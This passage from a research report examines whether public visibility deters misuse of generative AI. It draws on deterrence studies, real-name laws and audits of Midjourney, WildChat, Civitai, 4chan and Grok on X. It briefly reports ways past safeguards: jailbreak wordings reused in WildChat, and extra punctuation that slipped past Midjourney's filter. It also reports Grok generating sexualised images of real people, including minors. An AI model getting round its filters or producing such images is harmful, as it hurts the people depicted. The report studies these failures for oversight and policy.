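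A few bad examples raised trolling by 12 to 19 percentage points among people randomly assigned to see them. As with lying about a die roll, the increase is unlikely to carry over in full to NSII, but the experiment suggests that a feed with visible abuse can lead ordinary users to join in, not only people who arrived with bad intentions.

In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, J. Nathan Matias (2019) randomly chose which discussions in a science forum on Reddit would open with a statement of the community's rules. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions in a forum with 13 million subscribers. Posting the rules made newcomers' comments more than eight percentage points more likely to comply with them, and it raised the number of newcomers who took part by 70% on average.

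The rise in participation suggests that posting rules could offset some of the chilling effect of an audience, since lawful users may be more willing to speak in public when they know the hosts will not tolerate harassment. However, with 70% more newcomers, the number of rule-breaking comments may have risen even though the proportion fell. Matias's forum also had a large team of moderators who removed bad comments, so posting the same rules might do little in a feed where abusive images stay up.

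### Where the deterred people went

Many of these trials measured a single choice, so they could not separate people who gave up from people who moved elsewhere. The researchers recorded that a man had desisted when he closed the fake pornography site, but he could have opened a real one a minute later. A person who stops searching on Google may continue on another search engine. In the laboratory games, participants had nowhere else to go, so displacement could not happen.

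One study of watching eyes did also count offences away from the signs. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012), in *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, hung large signs above the bicycle racks at three places on a university campus where thefts had been most common. Each sign had staring eyes, a warning to thieves and the local police logo. Reported thefts at those racks fell from 39 in the year before the signs to 15 in the year after, a drop of 62%. On the rest of the campus they rose from 31 to 51. Across the whole campus they went from 70 to 68.

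Despite the study's weaknesses, the simplest explanation is that thieves moved to nearby racks without signs. The project would look very successful if only the racks with signs were counted, but 21 of the 51 thefts elsewhere happened at racks that had lost no bicycles the year before, often within a few hundred metres of a sign. Nettle and colleagues put the signs at the worst racks instead of choosing racks at random, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones even without any intervention. They also couldn't separate the effect of the eyes from that of the words or the police logo.

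The signs kept working, with eight thefts beneath them in the first six months and seven in the second. This is some evidence that the effect can last as people get used to the signs. Most eye experiments last only minutes, and SPSP's summary mentions one in which eyes had an effect only when people saw them briefly. But an individual thief may have seen the signs only once or twice, while a regular user of an image generator would see a notice that requests are public every day.

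To measure how much public visibility reduces misuse, an experimenter would have to randomly assign users to make public or private requests, then track both groups' use of private modes and, as far as possible, other services. This tracking matters even more for AI than for bicycles, because someone who wants to avoid an audience on X can ask Grok in private without leaving the site.

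## What happened when laws and technology made conduct more visible

Experiments with eyes and warnings mostly last minutes or months, and few follow people who have already done serious harm. Changes in law and technology affect those people too and can last for years. When a government opens a register or a website changes its rules on names, researchers can compare behaviour before and after the change, or compare people it affected with people it did not. These natural experiments are less reliable than randomised ones because something else may have changed at the same time.

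### Cameras

Security cameras make conduct visible to people who can call the police. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that cameras reduced crime modestly, with the largest effects in car parks and smaller ones in residential areas. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, cameras worked better when staff actively monitored them and when they were combined with other measures.

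Those other measures are also the main alternative explanation for the drop in crime. If a car park gets brighter lights, a guard and a camera in the same month, the camera may be credited with a drop that the lights or the guard caused. Evaluators disagree about how much to trust the review. The McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention* gave it four stars out of five, while 3ie, a non-profit that grades evidence on public policy, has low confidence in it.

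The result for active monitoring fits the prediction that visibility deters people when they expect somebody to recognise the offence and act. An unwatched camera is like a public feed of requests that nobody reads. But camera footage usually goes to guards or the police, so the closest equivalent in AI is a company that reviews its users' requests rather than one that publishes them.

### Telling the police and telling the public

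Sex-offender registers in the United States allow a more direct comparison between official and public visibility. A registration law requires people convicted of sex offences to give the police their address and other details, which the police keep confidential. A notification law makes those details public, through a file that anyone can inspect, a searchable website, letters to neighbours, or newspaper notices. Federal laws of 1994 and 1996 required every state to adopt both, but the states did so at different times.

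Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, used those differences to study about 328,000 reported sex offences in 15 states between 1991 and 2005. They argue that the timing of the laws had little to do with local crime trends. States often acted after one or two notorious crimes or to meet a federal deadline, and sex offences were falling during the 1990s.

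The police data did not show whether the person who committed an offence was already on a register. Prescott and Rockoff got around this by using the size of the register. Massachusetts included people convicted as far back as 1981, so it started with nearly 8,000 names, while Michigan's register was empty on the day its law took effect. An empty register can't change the behaviour of anyone on it. If offending falls anyway, the people responding must be those who are not on it and don't want to be. Any further change as the register grows probably comes from the people it lists. In simplified form, they estimated

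*change in offences = a + b × n*

where n is the number of registered offenders per 10,000 residents, a is the effect on people who are not registered, and b is the effect of each additional offender on the register. The table gives the results in reported sex offences per 10,000 residents a year. The average was 9.17.

| Law | Unregistered people (a) | Each registered offender (b) | Total effect with an average register (n = 16) |
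|---|---|---|---|
| Registration: police only | +0.36 (may be chance) | −0.098 | −1.21 |
| Notification, added to registration | −1.17 | +0.082 | +0.14 (may be chance) |

Registration with the police reduced reported offences by about 13% in a state with a register of average size, though the estimate falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The clearest reduction was in offences against neighbours and acquaintances, which makes sense if local police look first at registered offenders. Offences against strangers did not noticeably rise, so there was no sign that registered offenders had switched to strangers.

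Making the register public had two opposite effects. Publication seems to have deterred people who were not on the register, preventing 1.17 offences per 10,000 residents. But offending rose as the register grew, and on these estimates the benefit disappears at about 14 registered offenders per 10,000 residents, which is below the state average of 16.

Prescott and Rockoff explain the difference with a version of Becker's model. Telling the police where an offender lives raises his chance of getting caught if he offends again, but he can still keep his job, his flat and his friends. Public notification makes the punishment worse for someone with no conviction, which gives him more reason not to offend. Someone already on the public register is exposed whether he reoffends or not. Neighbours may harass him and employers may turn him away, so he has less to lose by going back to prison.

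Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man values his ordinary life at 10 and life in prison at 0, and that reoffending carries a 30% chance of prison. His expected loss from reoffending is 3. If publicity cuts the value of his ordinary life to 4, his expected loss falls to 1.2. The law has given him less reason to avoid reoffending, even though the sentence and his chance of getting caught haven't changed.

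Each additional offender on a public register was associated with a rise of 0.6% to 0.8% in offences by family and friends, by neighbours and acquaintances, and by strangers, though the estimate for family and friends could be due to chance. Supporters of notification had expected it to help neighbours avoid and watch offenders, which should have reduced offences against neighbours and acquaintances relative to other offences. The similar rises across all three groups suggest that exposure made offending more attractive in general.

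A rise in reporting could produce a similar result. Fewer than half of rapes and sexual assaults in the United States are reported to the police, and parents who learn that an offender lives nearby may become more likely to report suspicions. Prescott and Rockoff reasoned that this would affect reports of child molestation more than reports of rape. The increases were similar in absolute terms, at 0.047 and 0.040 offences for each additional registered offender. The increase for molestation was larger relative to how common the crime was, although that difference could be due to chance. Changes in reporting could therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

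The researchers ran the same analysis on car theft, fraud and four other crimes that the laws should hardly affect. Only two of the 24 estimates were statistically significant, and neither matched the pattern for sex offences. This makes a general trend in crime a less likely explanation for that pattern.

The evidence that publicity encourages reoffending is firmer than the evidence that it deters newcomers. When Prescott and Rockoff allowed each state to have its own long-term trend, the deterrent effect shrank from 1.17 to 0.51 and was no longer statistically significant. It stayed significant, however, when they left out the two states that had both kinds of law before their data began. The rise linked to larger public registers also shrank, from 0.082 to 0.050, but remained significant. Few states published a register while it was nearly empty, so the estimate of deterrence is also partly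 an extrapolation.

Prescott and Rockoff suggest that states should register all or most sex offenders with the police but identify only a small subset to the public. An AI company could similarly report serious misuse to the police without publishing the user's name. The comparison applies best to permanent, searchable records of a user's past abuse, because a register shows a conviction long after the crime, while a public feed shows a request as somebody makes it. Such a record could deter first-time misuse but leave users who have already been exposed with little reputation to protect. This second effect is probably weaker for AI users, because a humiliating post is usually much less damaging than a place on a sex-offender register.

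### Names and pseudonyms online

Online commenting is closer to AI use than sexual violence is, and websites can change what they reveal about commenters overnight. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, separate three features that people often lump together as "using real names":

- **Traceability:** somebody, such as the platform or the police, can link a comment to a real person.
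- **Durability:** a user can't easily discard one identity and create another.
- **Connectedness:** a comment can follow its author into other parts of life, such as work or family.

A South Korean law of July 2007 mainly made internet users easier to trace. It required the largest websites to use national registration numbers to verify users' identities before letting them post. Sites could still show other readers only a nickname. Online libel carried a sentence of up to three years in prison.

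In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared political discussions on a web portal that displayed nicknames with those on a newspaper site that had always displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law, and in the same period a year earlier.

| Site and year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nicknames, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
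| Nicknames, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |

Swearing fell on the site with nicknames but hardly changed on the site with real names, so a nationwide shift towards politeness is unlikely to explain the fall. However, most large Korean websites already checked identities at sign-up, so the 2007 law required nothing new of their users. The law may have worked mainly by reminding them that the authorities could find them. If so, it resembled the warnings that researchers have tested in randomised trials.

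The law also reduced the amount of abuse less than the percentages suggest. Over six months, the share of posts with swear words on the nickname site fell from 5.58% to 3.26%, but the number of such posts rose from 1,025 a month to 1,351 because people posted more than twice as much. Cho and Kim attribute swings in posting mainly to political controversies, so the law probably did not cause the increase.

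It is also unclear who changed their behaviour. Across all posts, swearing fell most clearly among people who posted often. But Cho and Kim also tracked individuals who had sworn in the month before the law, and found that light users became less likely to swear again while the heaviest users became more likely to. The group of frequent posters may have changed, with some abusive users leaving and others arriving.

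Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that abusive commenters moved to foreign news sites, which the law did not cover, but it gives no count. Cho and Kim found no significant fall in the number of people posting on the nickname site in the first three weeks (from 122 a day to 117), which is evidence against a mass departure. The number of posts fell from 462 a day to 388. This may have been a brief chilling effect, since posting later recovered.

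Collecting identities also exposed users to data theft. Index on Censorship (2011) reported that hackers had stolen the personal information of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites, and that the government then planned to scrap the rule. In August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck the rule down as a restriction on free speech, finding too little evidence that it had reduced abuse.

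Verification did improve posts on one Chinese social network for investors. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared that network with a similar one that introduced real-name checks later. Information quality on the first network improved relative to the second. This comparison is cleaner than the Korean one, but it concerns poor investment information, which is very different from harassment.

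The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its commenting rules twice, so Moore and colleagues could compare durable pseudonyms with something close to real names. Until December 2013, anyone could comment under any name, and a banned user could return under a new one. The site then required new users to verify their accounts through Facebook, although they could still display a pseudonym. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook's commenting system, which showed commenters' Facebook names and could show their comments to their friends.

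Moore later wrote in The Conversation that swearing and offensive terms fell significantly after the first change. This was partly because some of the worst offenders left, but people who stayed also used cleaner language. The site achieved this by making pseudonyms hard to replace, without displaying anyone's real name.

Moore and colleagues then measured the complexity of about 45 million comments. Their index rises with long words and with words that indicate reasoning or doubt, such as "because" and "perhaps", and falls with some other words, such as "absolutely". Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, the index rose by 0.24 points. For comparison, speeches by government and opposition members of the Swiss parliament differ by 0.32 points. The index fell after the second change.

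The index measures how people argue, not whether they abuse one another, so the fall does not show that real names made commenters nastier. The second comparison is weaker than the first because the researchers could follow only 8,805 people across it, all of whom had already used their Facebook picture on the Huffington Post. Some of them had probably been showing their real names already. For them, the main change may have been that friends and relatives could now see their comments. Moore and colleagues think this made people less inclined to argue with the other side.

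A change in moderation could also explain the results. The Huffington Post used human moderators and software throughout, and Moore and colleagues don't know whether its moderation policies changed along with its rules on names. The number of people commenting also fell sharply after the first change to those rules. Some of that drop came from removing fake accounts, but lawful users who disliked verification may have left too.

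Some people choose to attack others under their own names. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on a German petition website. Signers were supposed to give the site their real name and address, but could choose whether to show their name publicly. About a fifth of comments contained an insult, a swear word or an expression of disgust. Named commenters were slightly more aggressive than anonymous ones, by about 2% on the researchers' scale.

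Signers chose whether to display their names, so this difference does not show that displaying a name makes somebody more aggressive. The angriest signers may have cared most about the cause and wanted to put their names to it. Rost and colleagues think that people who attack a corrupt politician or a cruel company see themselves as defending a moral rule, so they feel no shame and expect readers to approve. Consistent with this, the difference was larger on controversial petitions and among commenters who used words about fairness.

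The same reasoning could apply to some misuse of generative models. A man who makes a degrading image of a politician he despises may be glad to have his name on it, while one who makes a fake nude of a colleague usually has more to hide. Publishing names should deter the second man more than the first.

### Reading and searching after 2013

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. Many people learned about the surveillance for the first time, though it did not suddenly increase that month. Researchers could therefore look for a chilling effect on reading and searching, which are lawful and normally feel private.

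Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic fell by nearly 30% after the revelations, and by more for the topics survey respondents considered most sensitive. Nearly all of these readers must have had innocent reasons, since an encyclopedia article on the Taliban is as useful to a student as to anyone else.

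News events are the main rival explanation for the fall. Interest in terrorism rises after an attack and then fades, and the Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, two months before the revelations, so some of the fall could be readers losing interest. The larger drop for sensitive topics supports the chilling explanation, but traffic to the most sensitive articles may also depend most on the news.

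In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) had people rate the sensitivity of 282 search terms, then compared Google searches for those terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013. Comparing terms by sensitivity helps separate the effect of fear of surveillance from a general change in how much people search. They concluded, as quoted in The Intercept (2016), that users became less likely to search for terms that "might get them in trouble with the U.S. government".

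In a Pew Research Center survey, 17% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used search engines. This figure is hard to compare with a fall in traffic, because people may not notice or admit what they have stopped looking up, and one person who stops can account for many missing visits. The survey and the traffic figures both suggest some chilling effect, but its size is uncertain.

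In 2013, people feared that a government agency might read their searches, so the results don't show how people behave when the readers might be friends or strangers. But they suggest that hiding requests from other users would not entirely remove the chilling effect, because some people will hold back if they think the company passes its records to the state.

### From crimes and comments to AI requests

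These cases isolate some features of visibility better than others. Police registers and the Korean law let an authority trace people, and both seem to have reduced some misconduct without showing names to the public. The Huffington Post's first change made identities harder to discard, which also seems to have reduced some misconduct. Public exposure has the most mixed record. It may deter people who have not yet offended, but it seems to encourage offending by some who have already lost their reputation.

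None of the cases isolates the central feature of a public AI service, which is that strangers can see a request as soon as someone makes it. The Huffington Post comes closest, but its comments were public under all three sets of rules, and only the identities attached to them changed.

AI users can also avoid an audience more easily than commenters can. A comment is meant for readers, so a troll who moves to a private page loses the people he wanted to provoke, but someone who makes a fake nude in private can still show it to others. The improvement among Huffington Post commenters therefore probably overstates what the same rules would do for image requests.

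Misconduct is also harder to detect in user requests than in the online studies. Those studies could count swear words, but a request for NSII can be polite. The findings on lawful behaviour may apply fairly well to public requests, though. Asking a chatbot how car bombs work is much like looking up "car bomb" on Wikipedia, and a reader who avoided the article in 2013 would have at least as much reason to avoid asking the question on a public feed.

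## Services and forums where users know their requests are public

People have been publicly requesting images from AI models since 2022, and many of their requests are on record. Nobody has published a comparable record from a private service with the same users, model and rules. The public records can therefore show that some people misuse a model even when others can see their requests, and how outsiders found out, but not how many people this visibility has deterred.

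### Midjourney's rules and the option to pay for privacy

Pillay's *David Holz* (2025), a profile in TIME, reports that Midjourney has more than 20 million members, with hundreds of thousands of people in its Discord chatrooms at any given time. Everyone in a shared room can see the pictures made there, and the company's terms let other members reuse and alter whatever is public.

Midjourney's Stealth mode hides a member's pictures only on the website, so other people in a shared room can still see pictures made there. Midjourney says full privacy requires both turning on Stealth mode and working in direct messages, a private server or the website's Create page.

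Midjourney warns in its current guidelines that a request can get past the automatic filter and still break the rules. Any member can flag someone else's image for a moderator, who can warn its creator, impose a time-out or block the account. Anyone who tries to sexualise a real person with the Editor, a tool for altering existing images, faces suspension or a ban without a refund.

Midjourney also allows each person only one account. If the company can enforce that limit, a banned user can't simply return under a new name. Introducing a similar restriction seems to have improved behaviour at the Huffington Post.

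Midjourney could compare how often people break the rules in public and in Stealth mode, though it has published no such figures. The comparison would be hard to interpret because people who pay for privacy differ from people who don't. Holz told The Verge that those who paid for it were usually commercial users.

Holz's remark about people who paid for privacy to make shock images is the only direct testimony about displacement on Midjourney. Subscriptions cost $10 or $30 a month at the time, so privacy was cheap for anyone who hoped, in Holz's words, to "make a living by causing outrage". But he didn't say how many people did this, or whether they would have worked in public if the company had not sold privacy. They may not have feared disapproval and only wanted to keep the pictures secret until they were ready to publish them.

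Holz also presumably noticed these people because they tried to publish their pictures. Someone who paid for privacy and sent a picture to a single victim would have been much harder to spot.

### Outside audits of Midjourney

In 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, searched users' requests to Midjourney on Discord. Any paying subscriber could see them, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. CCDH's *AI tool Midjourney is letting users generate racist and conspiratorial images* reports 100 examples, including antisemitic caricatures and realistic pictures of crimes that never happened. Midjourney said at the time that it had 68 "moderators and guides" as well as an automatic moderator.

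The audit is good evidence that visibility helps outsiders detect misuse, since CCDH found images that the company's safeguards had let through. It also shows that public visibility did not deter everyone. But it can't show how common misuse was, because CCDH was looking for bad examples among millions of requests, and 100 examples could be nearly all of the misuse or a tiny fraction of it.

Some of the users CCDH identified had large followings on social media and had promoted conspiracy theories before. A public request probably does little harm to such users' reputations, because their followers already know what they believe and may like the result.

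CCDH returned to Midjourney before the 2024 US election, this time writing its own requests to test whether image generators would produce election disinformation. The tools did so in 41% of tests overall, and Midjourney in 65%, according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*. CCDH (2024) also found evidence in Midjourney's public database that real users were already making images that could serve as election disinformation.

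Midjourney began blocking pictures of both candidates that March. The public database showed that harmless requests naming them had worked until a few days earlier. Public requests can help outsiders check when a company starts enforcing a rule, as well as what its users are doing.

The block did not work well. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* reports that in a retest later that year, Midjourney produced misleading pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in half the attempts, and that extra punctuation was sometimes enough to get past the filter. These results are from 2024 and may not describe the current filter.

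In another audit, *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) sent 161 prompts to each of five image models. The services blocked or censored 24% of the 805 attempts. Midjourney intervened least, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, accessed through Microsoft's Bing, intervened most.

The prompts concerned stigmatized people and subjects, such as illness, poverty and artistic nudity. Most were harmless, so Midjourney's low score doesn't mean it tolerated more abuse. It may have relied less on blocking single requests and more on punishing accounts. Riccio and colleagues found Midjourney particularly hard to test because repeated flagged prompts could get them banned from its Discord server. The threat of a ban could deter abusers, but it also gives auditors a reason to limit their tests.

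### Harmful requests in public datasets

Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, had a public Discord server in 2022 that worked much like Midjourney's. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected 1.8 million different prompts and 14 million images from the server for *DiffusionDB*. The server's rules banned hateful, sexual and violent images, moderators removed some of them, and a filter blurred images it classified as unsafe. The researchers still found prompts that sexualised female celebrities and others that asked for false images about vaccines and the war in Ukraine.

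DiffusionDB comes with no overall share of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues instead gave each prompt and image a score from an automatic classifier, and checked a sample by hand. Of the prompts that the text classifier flagged, only 36% were really "not safe for work" (its precision), and it caught about 67% of all such prompts (its recall). Anyone who uses the scores to estimate a share has to correct for both errors:

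*true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall = flagged share × 0.36 ÷ 0.67*

If, hypothetically, the classifier flagged 4% of prompts, the true share that are unsafe for work would be about 2.1%. That share would still not measure misuse, because it would include a nude painting of an imaginary person but not a fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs.

Two collections of text chats provide clearer numbers. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to people who agreed to have their chats released. They gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered another million from a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models and compare their answers.

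Other people could read these chats only later, without a name attached. The table also includes ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

| Collection | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | User messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged | 6.05% |
| WildChat | User messages that either OpenAI's tool or another classifier, Detoxify, flagged | 10.46% |
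| WildChat | User messages that both tools flagged | 3.73% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations in which OpenAI's tool flagged any message, from the user or the model | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, sample of 1,000 | User messages that OpenAI's tool flagged | 3.08% |
| ShareGPT | User messages that OpenAI's tool flagged | 0.16% |

WildChat's figure ranges from under 4% to over 10% depending only on the choice of tool. The tools also disagree in the newer *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbots. Detoxify gave the higher rate for users' messages on four of them, while OpenAI's tool gave the higher rate for the chatbots' replies on four.

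None of these figures measures the rate of misuse. Zheng and colleagues found many potentially harmful conversations that OpenAI's tool had missed. The tool may also flag harmless messages. In WildChat, 89% of the user messages it flagged were sexual, and an erotic story about invented adults may break a provider's rules without hurting anyone.

The rate in WildChat is 38 times the rate in ShareGPT. Much of that gap probably exists because ShareGPT users choose which conversations to share, as people do with Meta's opt-in Discover feed.

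It would be tempting to compare WildChat's 6% with the rate on a private chatbot and credit or blame publicity for the difference. Three features of these collections get in the way:

- **Consent notices:** WildChat's users had to accept an agreement and then confirm it. LMSYS-Chat-1M put consent in its terms of use, which many visitors presumably never read, and a notice can't deter someone who hasn't read it. A notice that people do read may send cautious users elsewhere, which raises the share of harmful requests.
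- **Anonymity:** Neither site required an account. Readers of the released chats could not easily identify or punish anyone, so the payoff model predicts little deterrence however many people read them.
- **Self-selection:** *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that WildChat's method may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. Its visitors came to test models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) shows that they tended to start with hostile and explicit prompts.

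Someone who feared being banned from ChatGPT more than having strangers read their requests could have used WildChat's anonymous access instead. Nobody has measured how many users thought this way.

WildChat also offers some evidence on whether abusers learn from one another. Many users pasted in exact copies of "jailbreaks" (wordings designed to make a model break its rules) that were circulating online. Zhao and colleagues found that only 211 users had used the most common one 3,903 times, or about 18 times each, and that it produced flagged output 62% of the time. That wording had spread through social media, but a public feed of requests could spread it in the same way.

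### Communities that welcome abuse

On Midjourney, a member who sees a harmful request can report it. On some other sites, readers offer to fulfil such requests, using a model on their own computer or account. Outsiders can see that somebody wants a picture, but usually not the prompt that produces it.

Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, lets users post "bounties", which are public requests with a reward. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, and 289 of those targeted women. Rewards averaged $5 to $6 across all bounties.

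Only 24 of the 323 were sexually explicit, but that may understate the danger. Most bounties on Civitai ask for a LoRA, a small add-on file that lets a model generate something new, such as a particular person's face. Someone who gets one through a respectable-looking request can then use it repeatedly to make explicit pictures in private.

Civitai placed a notice on many requests for real people's likenesses, saying that it allowed only work-safe images and giving the person depicted a way to request removal. The notice was missing from 10 of the 24 explicit requests. In August 2024 the site banned all bounties for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests continued.

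In one case, other users questioned a request in the comments. The requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Nobody could check this, and she had no way to confirm or deny it. Onlookers sometimes object to abuse, but here they could not stop it.

The number of public requests is also a poor guide to how many images people make, because a user who downloads a model can generate images at home without asking anyone. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models on Civitai for generating images of celebrities, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 targeted women.

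The Adult Requests board on 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, is much more openly abusive. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed it for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 16,876 requests for NSII, about 400 a day. Three-quarters targeted people who were not celebrities. At least 23% received a matching image or video in the same thread, and the figure is probably higher because the face-matching software missed some matches.

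About 91% of posts on the board were anonymous. But a fifth of all the NSII the researchers found came from 61 people who kept a username and posted at least five items each. The most prolific of them made 780. Cui and colleagues think these providers wanted recognition and, in some cases, customers for paid work on Discord or Telegram.

If so, names had the opposite effect from the one Holz described. A 4chan username lets a provider build a reputation without revealing who he is, so an audience can reward him at very little risk to himself. However, the researchers inferred these motives from providers' posts and did not interview the providers. The people who chose to use a name may also have been those who already wanted credit or customers.

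Requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. His popularity may have encouraged people to ask for images they would not otherwise have wanted, or people who already wanted images may have waited until someone was there to fulfil their requests.

Some providers told requesters that they were more likely to pick a target if the request gave her name and her relationship to the requester. A public request with these details could expose the victim even if nobody made the picture. Of the 61 providers, 17 also taught others how to generate images, so people on the board received instruction as well as approval.

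### What happened after a new US law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It passed the House on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether the House vote and the shutdown reduced activity on 4chan and two other forums, called Website A and Website B in the paper.

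They used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they built an estimate of what would have happened otherwise from sections of the same site that carried other pornography:

*effect = posts in the deepfake section − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)*

The weights add up to 1, and the researchers chose them so that the estimate closely tracked the deepfake section before the law passed. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis on each comparison section, as if the law had targeted that one, and ranked the results. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank divided by the number of sections. Only ten sections on 4chan were suitable, so even the most extreme result there could not have a p-value below 0.1.

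| Section | Average weekly gap after the law passed the House | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes: posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 0.167 |
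| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

Activity rose or held steady almost everywhere. The one apparent fall, in Website B's celebrity section, could be due to chance, or users may have stopped labelling their posts that way. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts on 4chan from the study period, and 86% were requests for NSII. Requesters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

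It is harder to say that the law or the shutdown caused the rise. On Website A, posting began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, before the House vote. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which may have distorted its figures. The comparison sections also carried ordinary pornography, so they would not reflect improvements in AI tools, which could have increased deepfake posting even without the law.

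Users of MrDeepfakes may have moved to these forums, in which case total abuse could have fallen even as each forum grew. But migration is unlikely to explain all of the growth. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while weekly posts on Website A alone rose by 737. Posts on the two sites may not be equivalent, and MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, but the gap is large.

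The law had been in force for only about four months when the study ended, so users were responding to a new threat rather than a record of prosecutions. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found no sign that the forums were removing images. Anyone, including the police, could read the requests on 4chan, but requesters had little reason to think anyone would identify them. Deterrence theory predicts that even a severe penalty will have little effect under those conditions.

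The people on these forums had also chosen places where others would approve of their requests or at least not object. They are probably among the hardest users to deter, so their persistence is weak evidence of how someone would behave on Midjourney, where they could lose a paid account. If enforcement became a serious threat, many could move to the private Discord and Telegram groups that 4chan users already link to, where researchers could no longer count their requests.

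## Grok on X: requests made in public at large scale

Requests to Grok on X reach a more mixed audience than requests for fake nudes on 4chan, where users have chosen an audience that approves. A user's relatives or employer may see what he asks Grok for. The woman in the photograph may see it too, because people mostly prompt Grok in replies to someone else's post. If an audience can deter misuse without much help from the company, it should have had some effect on X.

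xAI, the company that develops Grok, also offers it in private. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report of findings under Canada's privacy law for businesses, describes three versions. Besides the public @Grok account, there are two private versions: a chat window inside X, and a separate app and website. Nobody else can open what Grok makes there unless the user shares a link.

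### The surge and the response

The @Grok account could make images from March 2025 and edit them from about April. In July, xAI gave all three versions a better model that kept faces closer to the original photograph. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, xAI added an adult-content mode to Grok's website in August, and requests for @Grok to undress people escalated in December.

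On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X. The button took users to Grok's website, where the result stayed private unless they posted it. On 28 December, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls, whose ages the post estimated at 12 to 16, and X and xAI began to investigate.

Three days later, Elon Musk, who owns both companies, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

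The new button probably doesn't explain the surge by itself, since it had been available for most of those earlier nine days. The button also sent people to the website, so edits made there would not normally appear among @Grok's own posts. Imitation fits the timing better, although press coverage and the holidays may have contributed.

Musk warned on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X restricted @Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Around 14 January, it announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

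xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it began blocking sexualised deepfakes on @Grok on 8 January, the same day as the paywall, and extended the block to the private versions on 14 January. The announcements alone give the impression that the paywall was in place for several days before any filter.

Governments reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve internal documents about Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the chatbot by 12 January. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal case that day. California and Canada followed that week, and the Commission later opened a formal investigation.

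Regulators have been much slower to reach decisions. In June, the Canadian office found that X and xAI had broken the law by letting people make sexualised deepfakes without the subjects' consent. The companies disagreed and declined to suspend the image tool, but promised quarterly reports and annual outside audits. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and not issued a provisional finding.

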